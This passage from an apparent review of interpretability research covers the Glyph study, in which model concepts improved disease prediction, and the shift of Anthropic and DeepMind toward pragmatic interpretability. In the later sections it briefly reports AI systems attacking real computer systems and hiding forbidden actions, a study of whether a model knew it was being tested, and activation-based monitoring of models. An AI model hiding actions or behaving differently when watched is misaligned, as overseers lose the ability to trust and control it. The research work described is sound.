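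The clinical results from *Glyph*, published in November 2026, are among the best evidence that ordinary models contain something useful. Holland and colleagues compared their concepts with published markers of disease. An AI agent searched 342,647 medical papers and found 411 markers that the researchers could test on their own patients. For each of 21 diseases, they added ten *Glyph* concepts to a prediction based on the published markers. On patients from held-out groups, the average score rose from 0.749 to 0.774, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for dementia did not rise significantly, but the score for sepsis rose from 0.673 to 0.706.

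The best *Glyph* concepts also held up in new patients 65% of the time, compared with 41% for the best published markers. The comparison may favour *Glyph* somewhat, because its concepts came from patients at one of the same institutions, while other researchers had found the published markers in different populations.

Many of the original links between concepts and diseases were indirect. Fluid in the abdomen appeared to predict liver cancer, for example, but cirrhosis can cause both. After adjusting for other concepts and for factors such as age and smoking, only 27% of the 4,463 links remained significant. The concept for abdominal fluid lost 54 of its 68 links. The researchers acknowledge that the remaining links could still have hidden causes. All the patients had had abdominal scans, so the results may not apply to healthier people.

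One concept, a pattern in scans of the area around the liver and bile ducts, comes close to the kind of discovery microscope AI is meant to produce. It was linked to 96 of the 141 diseases studied, and 52 of those links remained after adjustment. The pattern is more common in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but this doesn't explain the links, and the researchers don't know what it represents. They suggest the model may have learned a sign of disease that doctors haven't recognized.

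Planted tests would not have predicted this success very well. Sparse autoencoders missed most of the features in several tests with artificial activations, yet they produced useful findings here. These results are consistent because a tool can miss most of the knowledge in a model and still find something valuable. Posner and colleagues' objection still applies. *Glyph* found patterns that predict disease, but medical research will have to establish whether any of them reveal how a disease develops.

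### Changing priorities at the frontier laboratories

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda said in a talk about that decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that one of the cases that influenced him was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being tested.

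Lindsey gives some reasons for these decisions that have nothing to do with whether extraction is possible. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can rely less on reading it. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know how the models were reasoning at the time. But Lindsey also says that a full account has proved difficult, and a sceptic could take the decisions as evidence that complete explanations of frontier models are far off.

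Lindsey is more optimistic about tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main protection. Monitoring means checking what a model is thinking at a given moment, such as whether it suspects it is being tested. A tool could do this well and still be unable to extract a general theory about proteins or planets.

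Investigations of real incidents could still provide the ordinary cases that planted tests need for comparison. For an investigation to count as a test, investigators would have to record each tool's results before checking them by other means, and report any that turn out to be wrong. They could then compare each tool's accuracy on frontier models with its scores on models with planted content.
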